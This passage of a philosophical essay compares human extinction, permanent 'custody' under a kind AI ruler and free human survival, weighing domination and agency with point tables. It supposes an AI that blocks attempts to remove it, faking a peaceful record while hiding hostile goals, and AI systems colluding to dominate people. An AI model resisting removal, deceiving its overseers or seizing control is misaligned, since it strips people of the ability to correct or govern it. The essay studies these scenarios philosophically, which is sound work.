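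The definition of existential catastrophe also raises a problem that Carlsmith leaves unresolved. Ord suggests measuring humanity's potential by the best future still open to it. But an AI ruler could still bring about very good futures if it wanted to, for example by freeing everyone. If a future counts as open whenever anyone, including the AI, could choose it, custody closes off nothing. Custody does close off every free future if people must be able to bring it about themselves, but that definition already includes a judgement about who should choose.

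### What people lose when they lose power

The philosopher Leonard Dung, who has defended an argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100, defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. The definition covers extinction and can cover survival under AI rule, but it implies nothing about how the two compare. Dung writes that the people affected would either die or suffer some other very significant harm.

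Dung's definition of disempowerment is also narrower than Pettit's definition of domination, because it requires an AI to use its power over people, not just have it. An AI that had this power but never influenced anyone's life would dominate people without disempowering them. A custodian that blocked every attempt to remove it would both dominate and disempower them.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who expects AI systems and humans to trade rather than fight, objected in an online discussion that Dung's definition covers very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, humans live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett roughly expects the first future and considers it acceptable. He considers the second much worse and less likely. Dung replied that he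 mainly had oppression or extinction in mind, but agreed that the futures differ in ethically important ways.

Disempowered people may have lost little comfort, as Barnett says, but a small share of income does not show whether they have a master. Luxembourg receives a tiny fraction of the world's income, yet its citizens govern themselves because laws and treaties restrain its larger neighbours. In Barnett's first future, humans would be relatively poor but free if they had courts that AI systems had to obey. If the AI systems treated them well only by choice, humans would be in custody, and whether they had lost much would depend on the value of agency, which income figures do not measure.

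In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is being under another's illegitimate power, whether or not anyone exercises it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food, form relationships and pursue meaningful projects. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each would be. Custody involves domination and disenfranchisement but little incapacitation, and extinction plausibly disenfranchises humanity too.

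Disenfranchisement in this sense concerns the species rather than its individual members. Bales notes that humanity would keep its influence even if one human dictator decided everything on a whim. That influence would matter little to a person who values self-government, since all but one of the 8 billion people would still have a master. The value of agency should therefore depend on how many people share in it, as well as on whether the ruler is human.

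People can also lose agency gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments respond to people partly because they need their work and cooperation, so AI systems that can replace both could erode human influence without a sudden takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. For example, elections might continue even though elected officials could not change what the AI systems did.

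Sienicki and Sienicki represent agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). They do not claim that anyone can yet measure it, and they leave open how to count influence that some people have and others lack. On their account, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every decision, but they need working institutions through which they can set important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI systems operate.

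### Adding agency to the example

If agency has final value, the simplest calculation adds a fixed number of points to each free life and none to each life in custody. A free life is worth 70 points before agency is counted, so it is worth 100 if agency adds 30 points and 280 if agency adds 210. A life in custody is worth 90 in both cases.

| Value of full agency | Share kept in custody | Custody, per life | Free survival, per life | C − E per generation | F − C per generation |
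|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 90 | 100 | 720 billion | 80 billion |
| 210 | None | 90 | 280 | 720 billion | 1,520 billion |
| 210 | One-fifth | 132 | 280 | 1,056 billion | 1,184 billion |
| 210 | Three-fifths | 216 | 280 | 1,728 billion | 512 billion |

Custody is 90 per cent of the way from extinction to free survival in the first row but about 32 per cent in the second, even though it is better than extinction by the same amount in both. Someone can therefore believe both that survival under a kind master would be a huge improvement on extinction and that humanity would lose most of what it could have had.

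If a failed revolt would lead to extinction, people in custody should attempt one only when the chance of success is high enough. That chance must be above 90 per cent if agency is worth 30 points, but only above about 32 per cent if agency is worth 210.

They also bear on whether custody would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith reports Ord's suggestion that such a catastrophe leaves people with only a small fraction of the value they could previously have reached. If only comfort counts, custody is worth more than free survival, so it is not a catastrophe in this sense. If agency is worth 210 points, custody leaves people with about a third of the value of free survival. If a small fraction means a tenth or less, agency must be worth at least 830 points for custody to count as a catastrophe, which is more than nine times the comfort in a life under custody. At that value, reducing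 a takeover's chance of causing extinction from 90 to 10 per cent gains only 8 per cent of the value of free survival, so Redwood Research's claim about that difference becomes plausible.

Adding 30 points to a free life puts it 10 points ahead of a life in custody, and so does deducting 30 points from the life in custody. The two methods differ in how custody compares with extinction. A deduction large enough to keep free survival ahead of custody with a comfort score of 165 makes the original custody worse than extinction. Adding 96 points to free survival for agency also keeps it ahead, by 166 to 165, but leaves the original custody at 90, still better than extinction. Only someone who thinks that thwarted agency is bad in itself, and not just the absence of a good, would have to deduct anything from lives in custody.

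A person could also make both adjustments, so that custody is worth 60 and free survival 100. She avoids counting the same loss twice only if she thinks that having a master makes people's lives go worse and, separately, that a world where people govern themselves is better. Even then, enough comfort could make up for lost freedom. With no deduction and agency worth 210, custody is worth more than free survival once custody's comfort score exceeds 280.

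### The choices that custody might leave

People in custody might still make many decisions for themselves. A tolerant AI could let them choose their work, friends and religion, and bring up their children as they liked. Towns could elect councils and run schools. People might even build new cities or spend decades on a scientific question. But they could not change the AI's aims, decide how much of the world's land and energy humans should have, or end their custody.

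How much agency this preserves depends on the weight of each kind of choice. Suppose someone gives equal weight to choices about private life, work, the local community, national politics and the direction of humanity. If the AI leaves people in control of only their private lives, they keep a fifth of their agency. Full agency is worth 210 points, so that fifth adds 42 and brings the value of custody to 132, about 47 per cent of the way from extinction to free survival. If the AI also leaves them in control of their work and local communities, they keep three-fifths of their agency, and custody is worth 216, about 77 per cent of the way.

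The weights matter even more when agency has a modest value. If agency is worth 30 points, custody equals free survival when it preserves a third of people's agency, because the 20 points lost equal the gain in comfort. If it preserves three-fifths, custody scores 108 to free survival's 100. If agency is worth 210 points, custody has to preserve just over 90 per cent of it to equal free survival. A person who thinks agency is worth only a little, and that most of it lies in private life, should therefore prefer custody to free survival.

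The local choices still matter however highly agency is valued. If custody preserves a fifth of people's agency, then as the value of agency rises, custody's position on a scale from extinction (0 per cent) to free survival (100 per cent) falls towards 20 per cent but never below it. If custody preserves none, its position falls towards zero.

There is no neutral way to set the weights. Counting every decision equally would make custody look generous, since almost everything a person decides in an ordinary week is local. Weighting decisions by how many people they affect would do the opposite, because a choice about humanity's direction might affect every later generation. The criterion that Sienicki and Sienicki propose also gives little credit to local choices, because choosing a career or electing a town council does not help people change what the AI does. And if only choices that no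 master could overrule count, permitted activities contribute nothing.

There is still a reason to give private choices some weight under AI rule. A woman who decides to leave a marriage and become a carpenter has shaped her life, though the AI could have stopped her. Giving her choices no weight would mean treating her like a prisoner whose every movement a guard directs. Both women are dominated, but this would ignore the difference in how far they have shaped their own lives.

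Her choice counts for less if the AI has shaped her wishes. Bales points out that AI systems could influence civilisation by changing what people believe and prefer, so that people still made decisions but made the ones the systems favoured. An AI could do the same to individuals. It might let everyone choose a career but ensure that nobody ever wanted to study how to replace the AI. A list of permitted choices would then overstate how much agency people keep under custody.

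How much humanity's shared choices matter also depends on whether they belong to individuals or to humanity as a whole. One person among 8 billion has almost no influence over the direction of the species, with or without an AI ruler. If agency is valuable only in proportion to each person's influence, she loses little when custody takes these choices away. If humanity's self-rule is instead valuable as a collective achievement, custody takes away the whole achievement, but there is no obvious reason to multiply its value by the population. A free humanity of 1 billion would govern itself as fully as one of 8 billion, so adding 210 points for every life assumes that self-rule is more valuable when more people take part in it.

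### Whether agency has to be good for someone

All these calculations can rank free survival first even though everyone in it lives less comfortably and, if agency is not part of well-being, has lower well-being. With agency worth 30 points, moving from custody to free survival counts as an improvement even though it lowers each person's well-being by 20 points. Critics can reasonably ask who benefits. The philosopher Larry Temkin discusses a principle he calls the Slogan, that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody. If the Slogan is true, agency can make free survival better only by being good for the people who have it, and it should be counted as part of their well-being.

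The Slogan is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the example. Extinction is worse for the people it kills, but it is hard to see how it could be worse for later generations, who would never exist. Anyone who counts custody as 720 billion points better than extinction in every later generation already accepts that a future can be better without being better for anyone who would otherwise have existed.

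Critics can give up the Slogan and keep a weaker principle, welfarism, which says that the value of an outcome depends only on how well lives go. This lets them count the well-being of future people and still exclude a separate value for agency. They can explain most of the appeal of free survival by saying that autonomy is good for people. To test whether any of that appeal remains unexplained, it helps to look for a kind of agency whose loss would barely harm individuals.

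Collective self-government comes close to a case of people valuing agency for itself, because each person's share of influence is so small. Manuel Quezon, a president of the Philippines, famously said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Many people who have lived under foreign rule would agree, and few of them think their own vote would transform their lives. But Quezon also gave a reason, which was that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. That makes self-rule valuable as protection against bad government, and people in permanently comfortable custody do not need that protection. Those who would still prefer self-rule when it protects people from nothing have a reason to give agency final value, but they may think it worth less than the 20 points of comfort that everyone would give up for it.

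Sen's distinction suggests another reply to the welfarist. People regularly pursue aims that leave them worse off, and nobody thinks them confused for doing so. If a generation knowingly chose to be free and less comfortable, ranking free survival first would respect their judgement about their own future. This reply is weaker for people born into custody who have never wanted to govern themselves. Agency could still have final value in their case, but freeing them would make them less comfortable for the sake of something they did not ask for.

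A high value for agency also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose a comfort score below zero means a life with more misery than enjoyment. If agency is worth 210, a free life with a comfort score of −100 is worth 110, more than a comfortable life in custody. The person living it might reasonably wish she had never been born, even though, by this measure, her freedom made the world better.

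One way to avoid this is to say that agency adds value only to lives that are worth living for the people who have them. Another is to return to the idea that freedom is valuable only for what it makes possible. The miserable person's freedom then counts only if she can do something worthwhile with it, and extreme misery may prevent her. But people in custody can still do many worthwhile things, so on this view free survival ranks first only if the things nobody can do under a master, such as deciding together how humanity should live, are worth more than the comfort people give up to do them.

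## Whether power that is never used takes anything from a comfortable life

People under AI rule cannot decide together how humanity should live, but they can do most other things. A woman living under it might study, marry, travel and speak her mind for eighty years without the AI ever interfering. However freedom counts, how much people lose under AI rule depends on whether she has missed anything in those years.

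If she has missed nothing, nothing should be deducted from her well-being. Her right to be free then protects her only against interference, so an AI that gained its power quietly and never used it may not have wronged her. Custody contains as many free lives as free survival does, so a rule that puts freedom first ranks custody higher because it is more comfortable. Custody also keeps most of the value of agency, except the value of decisions that the AI would block.

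### Permission and power

In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a New York University seminar in September 2026, Pettit defends the view that she has lost something. Like the worker in his example who has a tolerant employer, she has permission to choose, but Pettit distinguishes this from freedom.

Critics say this makes republicans worry about things that merely could happen. Pettit replies that the critics confuse two kinds of possibility. The possibility that some agent will one day gain the power to interfere with a person should worry her only as far as it is likely. But if an existing agent can interfere with her whenever it chooses, its power is already part of her situation. She then has reason to worry about the power itself, however unlikely the agent is to use it.

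This distinction separates custody from free survival even when the risks are equal. People in free survival might face a 1 per cent chance that somebody builds an AI that takes over and mistreats them, while people in custody might face the same chance of mistreatment by the AI already in charge. On Pettit's account, only the people in custody are dominated.

People can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit considers someone who learns only afterwards that another agent could have interfered with her basic choices for some period. He thinks she will recognise that she was badly placed then, though she felt nothing. The dominating agent, however, must know about its power, because an agent that does not know it can interfere is in practice unable to. A superintelligence that ruled in secret would therefore dominate people, but an AI that did not know it could overpower its makers would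 not.

Pettit allows that such power may always be somewhat bad, even over a single choice. He finds it clearly objectionable when it threatens a person's basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in her society, such as whom she associates with, where she lives and how she manages her affairs. It then amounts to domination of the person. An AI custodian with power over everything would dominate everyone as a person, whereas an AI with unchecked control of just the street lighting would dominate only some choices.

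A custodian could soften its rule without giving up this power. Pettit observes that a state can dominate citizens by preventing them from leaving, by singling some out, or by imposing whatever general laws it likes. People in custody could not leave the AI's reach, make it treat like cases alike, or vote down its policies. If it chose to govern by fair general laws, they would be safer from day to day, but they would still depend on its willingness to keep to those laws. Pettit tests whether citizens control a state by asking whether those who dislike a decision have reason to attribute it to tough luck rather than a hostile will. People in custody might correctly believe that the AI meant them no harm, but they would have reason to believe this because of its character, not because they shared control over its decisions.

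None of this shows how large the loss is. The AI's power can be an actual fact and a separate ground for complaint, and still make a comfortable life only half a point worse. The argument for a large loss relies mainly on the judgement that a slave with a kind master is badly off even if the master leaves him alone, and other philosophers explain that judgement differently.

### Inferiority to a machine

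The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people object to slavery and caste because they set one person beneath another. As Pettit reports the account, one person can be inferior to another because the other has power over her, has more power over third parties than she does, or receives more regard for no good reason. The inequality must also show up in how they relate. The stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker one submits to it, perhaps by feeling afraid or by being grateful that the other holds back.

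Pettit illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Suppose the law gives Torvald power over Nora, but he regrets having it and is full of goodwill. He still dominates her by Pettit's definition, but by Kolodny's definition, as Pettit reads it, such goodwill would be enough to solve the problem.

Kolodny also holds that a person can be inferior only to another individual, natural person, so ranking someone beneath a collective body such as a state is "a kind of category mistake". When citizens complain of being inferior to the state, he looks for the officials who make its decisions. An AI custodian might make its decisions without any such officials. If a company's directors controlled the AI, everyone else could complain of being inferior to them, but then the directors would be the masters and the AI their instrument.

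Kolodny's account of equal influence gives a similar result. If a person has as much opportunity as anyone else to influence a decision, nobody's greater influence makes her inferior. In custody, no human has any influence over the AI's most important decisions, so all humans have equal influence over them. As it stands, then, the account supports no deduction for having the AI as a master. It may even count in custody's favour. If human hierarchies made the average free person's life 5 points worse and a custodian abolished them, custody's lead over free survival would grow from 20 points per life to 25.

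Part of the complaint may remain. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable even without inferiority, though he finds inferiority the more obvious evil. It is also unclear why only natural persons can be superiors. A person cannot stand above or below a committee, so the point about category mistakes is convincing there, but it is less convincing for a single AI that talks to people, makes decisions about them and regards them as its pets. Someone who finds it demeaning to live under such an AI has a reason to extend Kolodny's account to machines.

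On the extended account, custody could be a severe case of inferiority. Kolodny thinks inequalities of power matter less when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, and custody is none of these. But the loss would still depend on attitudes. People who thanked the AI for its restraint would be its inferiors, while people who were indifferent to that restraint might not be, provided the AI neither used its power over them nor welcomed having it. Pettit objects that this lets the powerful blame the weak for submitting. His objection is fair about slavery, but it does not show that people who are content, unafraid and uninterested in their master lose 30 points of well-being.

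### Power as a source of risk

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that a slave with a kind master is less free than other people, but they give unused power no weight of its own. According to Moen's *The Republican Dilemma* (2020), they hold that only physical prevention makes a person unfree, and that a master's power matters because it makes prevention more likely. Goldwater reports that they accept the implication that whether the slave will suffer interference is a matter of probability, which depends on the facts about his master and not on the idea of a master.

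The relevant probability is the chance that the master would stop someone who tried to act. So even on Carter and Kramer's view, people are unfree to remove a custodian that would block the attempt, whether or not anyone ever tries. People can also lose the freedom to combine actions. If the AI would silence any critic who organised a movement, people could criticise it or organise, but not both. An AI that never uses its power because it would tolerate almost anything therefore takes much less from people than one that never uses it because everyone stays within its limits.

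Republicans and their critics often agree about who is free. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, suggests that this might be because domination and likely interference are ultimately the same thing, or because they are different things that usually occur together. Moen concludes that the two sides' judgements match for Pettit's version of republicanism, because institutions that protect people against interference they have not authorised also make them freer in Carter's sense.

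Living under a human master's unchecked power is risky because masters lose their tempers, run into debt and leave their slaves to crueller heirs. An AI might do none of these things. If its kindness never wavered, people could have an absolute master and very little risk of interference, so the two accounts of freedom would no longer agree. Judgements about historical slavery are a poor guide to that case, because those slaves faced both absolute power and a serious risk of interference.

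Kramer removes the risk in his own example, which Simpson (2017) describes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. A giant could overpower everyone around him but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. Many people will agree about the giant and hesitate about an AI custodian, but gentleness is not the only difference between them. The giant stays out of his neighbours' affairs, while the custodian runs people's world and would stop them from taking it back.

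Republicans object that if only the probability of interference matters, a slave can make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer can reply that a slave who has to flatter loses some combinations of actions, because he is not free to act without flattering. This is a good answer when the master demands flattery. But when the master's kindness is unconditional, the slave has no need to flatter, and the republican has to argue instead that the power is bad in itself. Simpson notes that wording can sway people's judgement here, with "She will not interfere, but she could" favouring the republican conclusion and "She could interfere, but she will not" favouring the opposite one.

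### Whether free people meet the republican standard

Simpson objects that nobody could meet Pettit's standard, which counts a person as free from a powerful agent only if something other than the agent's goodwill restrains it. People in a society always live among others who could gang up on them.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them can interfere with him together, but none can do it alone. In one case, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to help. The slave clearly depends on their refusal, because the attack could go ahead if either changed her mind. In another case, all three masters are benevolent. Two of them would now have to change their minds before an attack could happen, but the slave still has reason to keep on good terms with them, and only their goodwill holds them back. Simpson concludes that they dominate him jointly.

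He sets the argument in parts of rural India where upper-caste villagers have attacked Dalits, people whom the caste system treats as untouchable, for drawing water from a shared well. Suppose everyone in a village comes to reject caste, and a Dalit man now uses the well without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' convictions protect him, so by Pettit's standard he is still not free.

Pettit might say that villagers with no plan to attack have no joint power to do so. Simpson argues that this reply would undermine Pettit's own account, which relies on citizens to keep the state from dominating them, in the last resort by revolution. Most citizens have no plan for a revolution. Either they have the power to resist a government even while unorganised, in which case they also have the power to attack any individual, or they lack that power and the government dominates them all.

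Pettit answers that citizens can act together only on plans that their constitution and customs provide, such as voting and protesting. Drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this gives them no plan for attacking cyclists. But a group dominates someone if its members know they can count on one another, like racists in a café who would all back the first of them to insult a newcomer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by the political theorist Frank Lovett, that a group can dominate if its members have worked out how to act together or are about to.

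This reply makes freedom possible, but it also makes freedom depend partly on attitudes. Because the villagers have changed their minds about caste, they cannot count on one another to attack the man at the well. If a change of heart among many people can free him, it is harder to explain why a single master's change of heart could never free those under him. Pettit can still distinguish the two cases, because a villager who relapses needs accomplices and cannot rely on finding any, while a custodian can interfere simply by deciding to.

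The same test applies to free survival if people share the world with many advanced AI systems. Each system might be too weak to take over alone, yet together they would dominate people if each could count on the rest to join in. Copies of one system might be able to count on each other more easily than human strangers can, so a world with no single AI ruler would not automatically be free of AI domination.

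Simpson's argument changes the ranking because the example treats people in free survival as fully free. If they instead dominate one another as badly as a custodian would, a deduction of 30 applies to both outcomes, and a life is worth 60 in custody and 40 in free survival. Custody then leads by 160 billion points per generation, as it does when only comfort counts. With a deduction of 30 for custody, free survival ranks first only if the deduction for domination among its people is less than 10 points each.

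Simpson denies that this domination is mild, and says that readers in stable, prosperous places underestimate how easily crowds turn violent. But equality may make domination less bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about two equally matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other. Andreas Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae thinks they only depend on each other's will, because what is wrong with slavery and tyranny is unequal status. If MacRae is right, free people who are equally exposed to one another lose nothing through domination, but an AI that outranks everyone still takes something from them.

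Simpson's solution is to lower the standard for freedom. He argues that people can be free even when others have the power to interfere with them, as long as those others have enough civic virtue, meaning a settled unwillingness to interfere wrongly. The man at the well can be free by this standard, but it seems that people ruled by a virtuous AI can be too. Simpson could still object that the AI makes people subordinate, since he finds subordination an attractive explanation of why slavery is wrong. He would then have to explain how a person can be subordinate to a machine.

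### How small risks add up

These views lead to very different values for a life in custody. Suppose that each person there has a 1 per cent chance of suffering interference that would lower the value of her life by 50 points. Someone who counts only this risk deducts half a point from 90 and values the life at 89.5. Someone who thinks that having a master lowers the value by 30 points, whatever the master does, puts it at 60. Pettit's reasoning supports both deductions, because he recognises concerns about both the probability of interference and the power to interfere, but the extra half-point hardly matters here.

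The risk alone would bring custody down to the level of free survival if the chance of losing 50 points were 40 per cent. A person who is unsure whether unused power makes a life worse could also multiply the 30-point loss by her confidence that it does. If she adds the half-point loss from risk, she needs to be more than 65 per cent confident before free survival scores higher.

The probability view looks much less favourable to custody over a long period. Suppose the AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that it stays friendly for 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that it turns hostile at some point is about 63 per cent.

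The loss depends on when the AI turns hostile and what it does next. If it never becomes friendly again, people can expect about 632 friendly years out of the first 1,000. If hostility takes 50 points from every life, the average loss over the period is 18.4 points. If hostility means extinction, the average loss is 33.1 points, slightly more than the fixed deduction of 30. Free survival is worth 560 billion per generation in all these cases.

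| Assumption about custody | C − E per generation | F − C per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent chance per life of losing 50 points | 716 billion | −156 billion |
| Fixed loss of 30 points for having a master | 480 billion | 80 billion |
| 0.1 per cent yearly risk of hostility costing 50 points, over 1,000 years | 573 billion | −13 billion |
| 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, over 1,000 years | 455 billion | 105 billion |
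| 0.1 per cent yearly risk of hostility costing 50 points, over 10,000 years | 360 billion | 200 billion |
| 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, over 10,000 years | 72 billion | 488 billion |

The risk falls mainly on later generations. The chance that the AI turns hostile during the first century is less than 10 per cent, so people who live through the takeover might reasonably expect a comfortable life. If hostility lowers comfort by 50 points, the expected comfort of people in custody falls below that of free people only after about 511 years. A fixed loss for having a master, however, applies in full from the first generation.

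Free people could also destroy themselves. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent each year, free survival is worth an average of 354 billion per generation over the first 1,000 years. Custody with the same risk of extinction is ahead again, at 455 billion, because it is more comfortable. Someone who counts only risk therefore needs to know whether an AI ruler is more dangerous to people than free people are to themselves, and they can't learn that from the length of the future.

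The assumption that each year brings an independent risk also matters. It is reasonable if the AI might change its goals as it rewrites itself, or meet circumstances in which its old goals lead it to harm people. But the AI's character might instead be fixed, with people unsure what it is. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI is secretly hostile and a 99 per cent chance that it will always be kind, the total risk is 1 per cent however long custody lasts.

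Custody is comfortable and permanent by definition, so it would end if the AI turned hostile. If people somehow knew that the AI would stay kind forever, someone who objected to its power only because it might turn hostile would have no reason to value custody less. The risk belongs to the decision to accept an AI ruler without being sure what it will do. A person who lowers the value of custody to allow for hostility, and then lists hostility as a separate possible result of that decision, counts the risk twice.

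### What people could learn about a custodian

Someone who counts only risk should care about the AI's record. Suppose people start out thinking the AI is equally likely to be a kind that will never turn hostile or a kind that has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning hostile each year. After 1,000 peaceful years, the probability that it is the risky kind should fall from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent, and after 3,000 years to about 5 per cent.

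But a superintelligence could interfere with this evidence. Rost points out that it could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell how life would have gone without it. An AI waiting for a better moment to act against people could produce the same peaceful record as one that meant them well. People would learn more from tests that the AI could not foresee, or from methods that revealed its goals directly. To trust the results, though, they would need to understand a mind far more capable than their own.

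Anyone who extends Kolodny's account to machines would find much of the evidence in people's behaviour. Signs that they felt grateful to the AI for leaving them alone, or hid their opinions from it, would support a larger deduction. Evidence that the AI enjoyed its position would also matter, even if it never harmed anyone.

On Pettit's view, even 3,000 years of kindness from the AI would remove none of the 30-point loss, because he already grants that a master may be kind and still dominate. He would need evidence that the AI could not interfere, or that people could stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepts an internal restraint only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Proof that the AI was incapable of choosing to interfere could therefore remove the whole loss.

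An outside check might also satisfy him. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals could restrain one another, which might reduce domination. But to be free, people would need some control over how the systems did this. If people had no such control, and the systems could count on one another to cooperate, people would have a group of masters instead of one.

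## Whether domination is an evil or the absence of a good

People who agree on how much worse a dominated life is than a free one can still disagree about whether a dominated life is better than no life at all. Suppose that, counting only freedom, a free life is 100 points better than a dominated one. Someone who thinks of domination as an evil, like pain, takes 100 points from every dominated life, while someone who thinks of freedom as a good, like friendship, adds 100 points to every free life and takes nothing from dominated ones.

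| Reading | Extinction, per life | Custody, per life | Free survival, per life | C − E per generation | F − C per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination is an evil | 0 | 90 − 100 = −10 | 70 | −80 billion | 640 billion |
| Freedom is a good that custody lacks | 0 | 90 | 70 + 100 = 170 | 720 billion | 640 billion |

Free survival is 80 points per life better than custody whether domination is an evil or the absence of a good, so the distinction doesn't affect a choice between those two outcomes, but it matters once extinction is possible. If a laboratory goes by the ranking alone and can stop a murderous AI only by installing a custodian, it should install one if domination is the absence of a good, and let everyone die if domination is an evil. If a failed revolt against a custodian would lead to extinction, people who regard domination as the absence of a good should revolt only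 when their chance of success is above 53 per cent, while people who regard it as an evil should revolt even if they are certain to fail.

The loss could also be partly an evil and partly a missing good. If 40 of the 100 points are an evil and 60 a missing good, custody is worth 50 and free survival 150. Custody is worse than extinction only if the evil exceeds 90 points. Likewise, someone who is unsure which reading is right, and goes by expected value, should prefer extinction to custody only if she is more than 90 per cent confident that domination is an evil. If freedom is worth 1,000 points instead of 100, just over 9 per cent confidence is enough.

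### How pain differs from missing pleasure

Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, imagines that an excruciating back pain stops him on his way to buy an ice cream. He misses the pleasure of the ice cream and is also in pain. If the stand had been closed, he would have missed only the pleasure. A theory of well-being therefore needs goods, evils and a neutral point between them, and we cannot tell from a list of goods which of their absences are evils. *An Introduction to Ill-Being* also warns against assuming that a theory of what makes lives go well can easily explain what makes them go badly.

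Having a master might be an evil, like the back pain, or the absence of a good, like the closed stand. Mathison argues that autonomy has no bad counterpart, so even a complete lack of it is neutral for the person. *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* describes the opposite view, that a lack of autonomy is an evil and full autonomy can at most bring someone up to an untroubled, neutral level.

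Minimalists treat health and every other apparent good as only the absence of something bad, so on their view no life can be worth more than zero. If the highest possible comfort score is 100, custody's 90 becomes -10 and free survival's 70 becomes -30. Extinction, at zero, then ranks above free survival even before anyone counts domination. Ranking extinction above custody but below free survival requires a mixed view, on which comfort is a real good and domination is a real evil.

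*Less than Zero?* (2022) supports part of the view that domination is an evil. It maintains that certain experiences are "robust bads", which a theory of ill-being has to recognise. Fear and humiliation are plausible examples, but the comfort score already includes them. A power that nobody uses or feels is not an experience, so anyone who counts it as an evil needs a separate argument.

One such argument starts from the fact that freedom from domination is itself an absence. A hermit has no master and no toothache, and nobody would count each ailment he lacks as a separate good in his life. If having no master is like having no toothache, it raises a free person's life to neutral but no higher. But people who praise freedom often also mean arguing about laws, making them and changing course together. Those are activities, and someone who cannot take part in them misses a good.

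A comparison with nature helps to separate the evil of domination from the absence of a good. Suppose a people's climate determines where they live, when they work and what they can build. They are as comfortable as people in the AI's custody and have no more say over their future, but nobody dominates them. If their lives are worth 90 and lives in custody are worth 75, having a master is an evil of 15 points, and the rest of the 100-point loss is a missing good. Someone who values the two lives equally has no reason to count any of the loss as an evil. A republican will probably see a difference, but it would have to exceed 90 points to put custody below extinction.

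People can complain about missing goods as well as evils, so domination need not be an evil just because dominated people seem to have a complaint and a woman who merely cannot sing does not. An heir whose trustee keeps her inheritance has a serious grievance even if she lives comfortably without it. A slave who demands her freedom is comparing her life with a free one, and the free life is better whether domination is an evil or the absence of a good. To show that custody is worse than extinction, she would instead have to complain that anyone had let her be born.

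### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar thinks that everyone could make that complaint. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he defends his argument that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. By calling absent pain "good", he means that it is better than the pain the person would have had. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, because it involves no pain, while existing has no advantage over never existing, because someone who never exists is not deprived of pleasure.

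Benatar supports this asymmetry with judgements he thinks it explains. People have a duty not to create children who would be miserable, but no duty to create happy ones. Someone who creates a child who suffers can regret it for the child's sake, but nobody can regret, for a child's sake, not having created it. People are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but they need not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty planet.

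One way to test whether someone sees domination as an evil or as the absence of a good is to ask whether she would be relieved to learn that the dominated people did not exist. Someone who believed that the inhabitants of a distant planet were in agony would be relieved to learn that the planet was empty, but not if she had believed only that they had no music. Now suppose she believed that they were healthy, sociable and content under a kind and permanent master. Relief at finding the planet empty would suggest that she thinks domination is a grave evil. If she would have pitied them but feels no relief, she probably regards freedom as a good they lacked. Relief seems out of place when people enjoy most of their days. Many people would still refuse to create such a population, but a side constraint against subjecting anyone to a master explains the refusal without implying that the lives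 would be bad.

Benatar's argument gives a much stronger result for people who would be born into custody. If domination is an evil, extinction spares them from it, and the absence of their comfort deprives nobody. Extinction is then better for them however small the evil is, because the 90 points of comfort cannot outweigh it. If domination is only the absence of a good, it adds nothing to the case against their being born. But Benatar would still say that their ordinary headaches and griefs make existence a harm, and free people have those too. His argument therefore favours extinction over free survival as well, so nobody can use it against custody alone.

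Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, notes that Benatar asks only whether existence is better or worse for the person, leaving open whether happy lives make the world better. Someone could accept Benatar's argument and still rank survival under AI rule above extinction for impersonal reasons.

Thaddeus Metz objects that the asymmetry doesn't show existence to be a harm unless the amounts of pleasure and pain are compared. Benatar replies that the amounts are irrelevant, because pleasure gives existence no advantage over never existing. Elizabeth Harman, whom Draper discusses, suggests that people have stronger reasons to avoid causing suffering than to cause good experiences. On her account, comfort would count for something against the evil of domination. Draper finds the account incomplete because it doesn't explain why people have a much stronger reason to add decades of happiness to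 an existing life than to create someone who would enjoy decades of happiness.

Campbell Brown raises a consistency problem for Benatar's claim that people should be indifferent between never existing and a life that contains good things and nothing bad. Two such lives must then each be equal to never existing, even if one contains much more pleasure and is clearly better than the other. If custody and free survival were both painless, and custody only lacked the good of freedom, each would tie with extinction, although a free life would be 80 points better than a life in custody. No single number for extinction fits all three judgements, so someone who accepts them cannot put extinction on the same scale as the other outcomes.

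Draper accepts the asymmetry but not Benatar's conclusion. She holds that a person's pain is bad whether or not the person ever exists, while their pleasure has value only if they exist at some time. The standards for comparing the person's life with their never existing therefore depend on which of the two happens. Draper proposes applying both sets of standards. If they agree, they settle the ranking. If they disagree, the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

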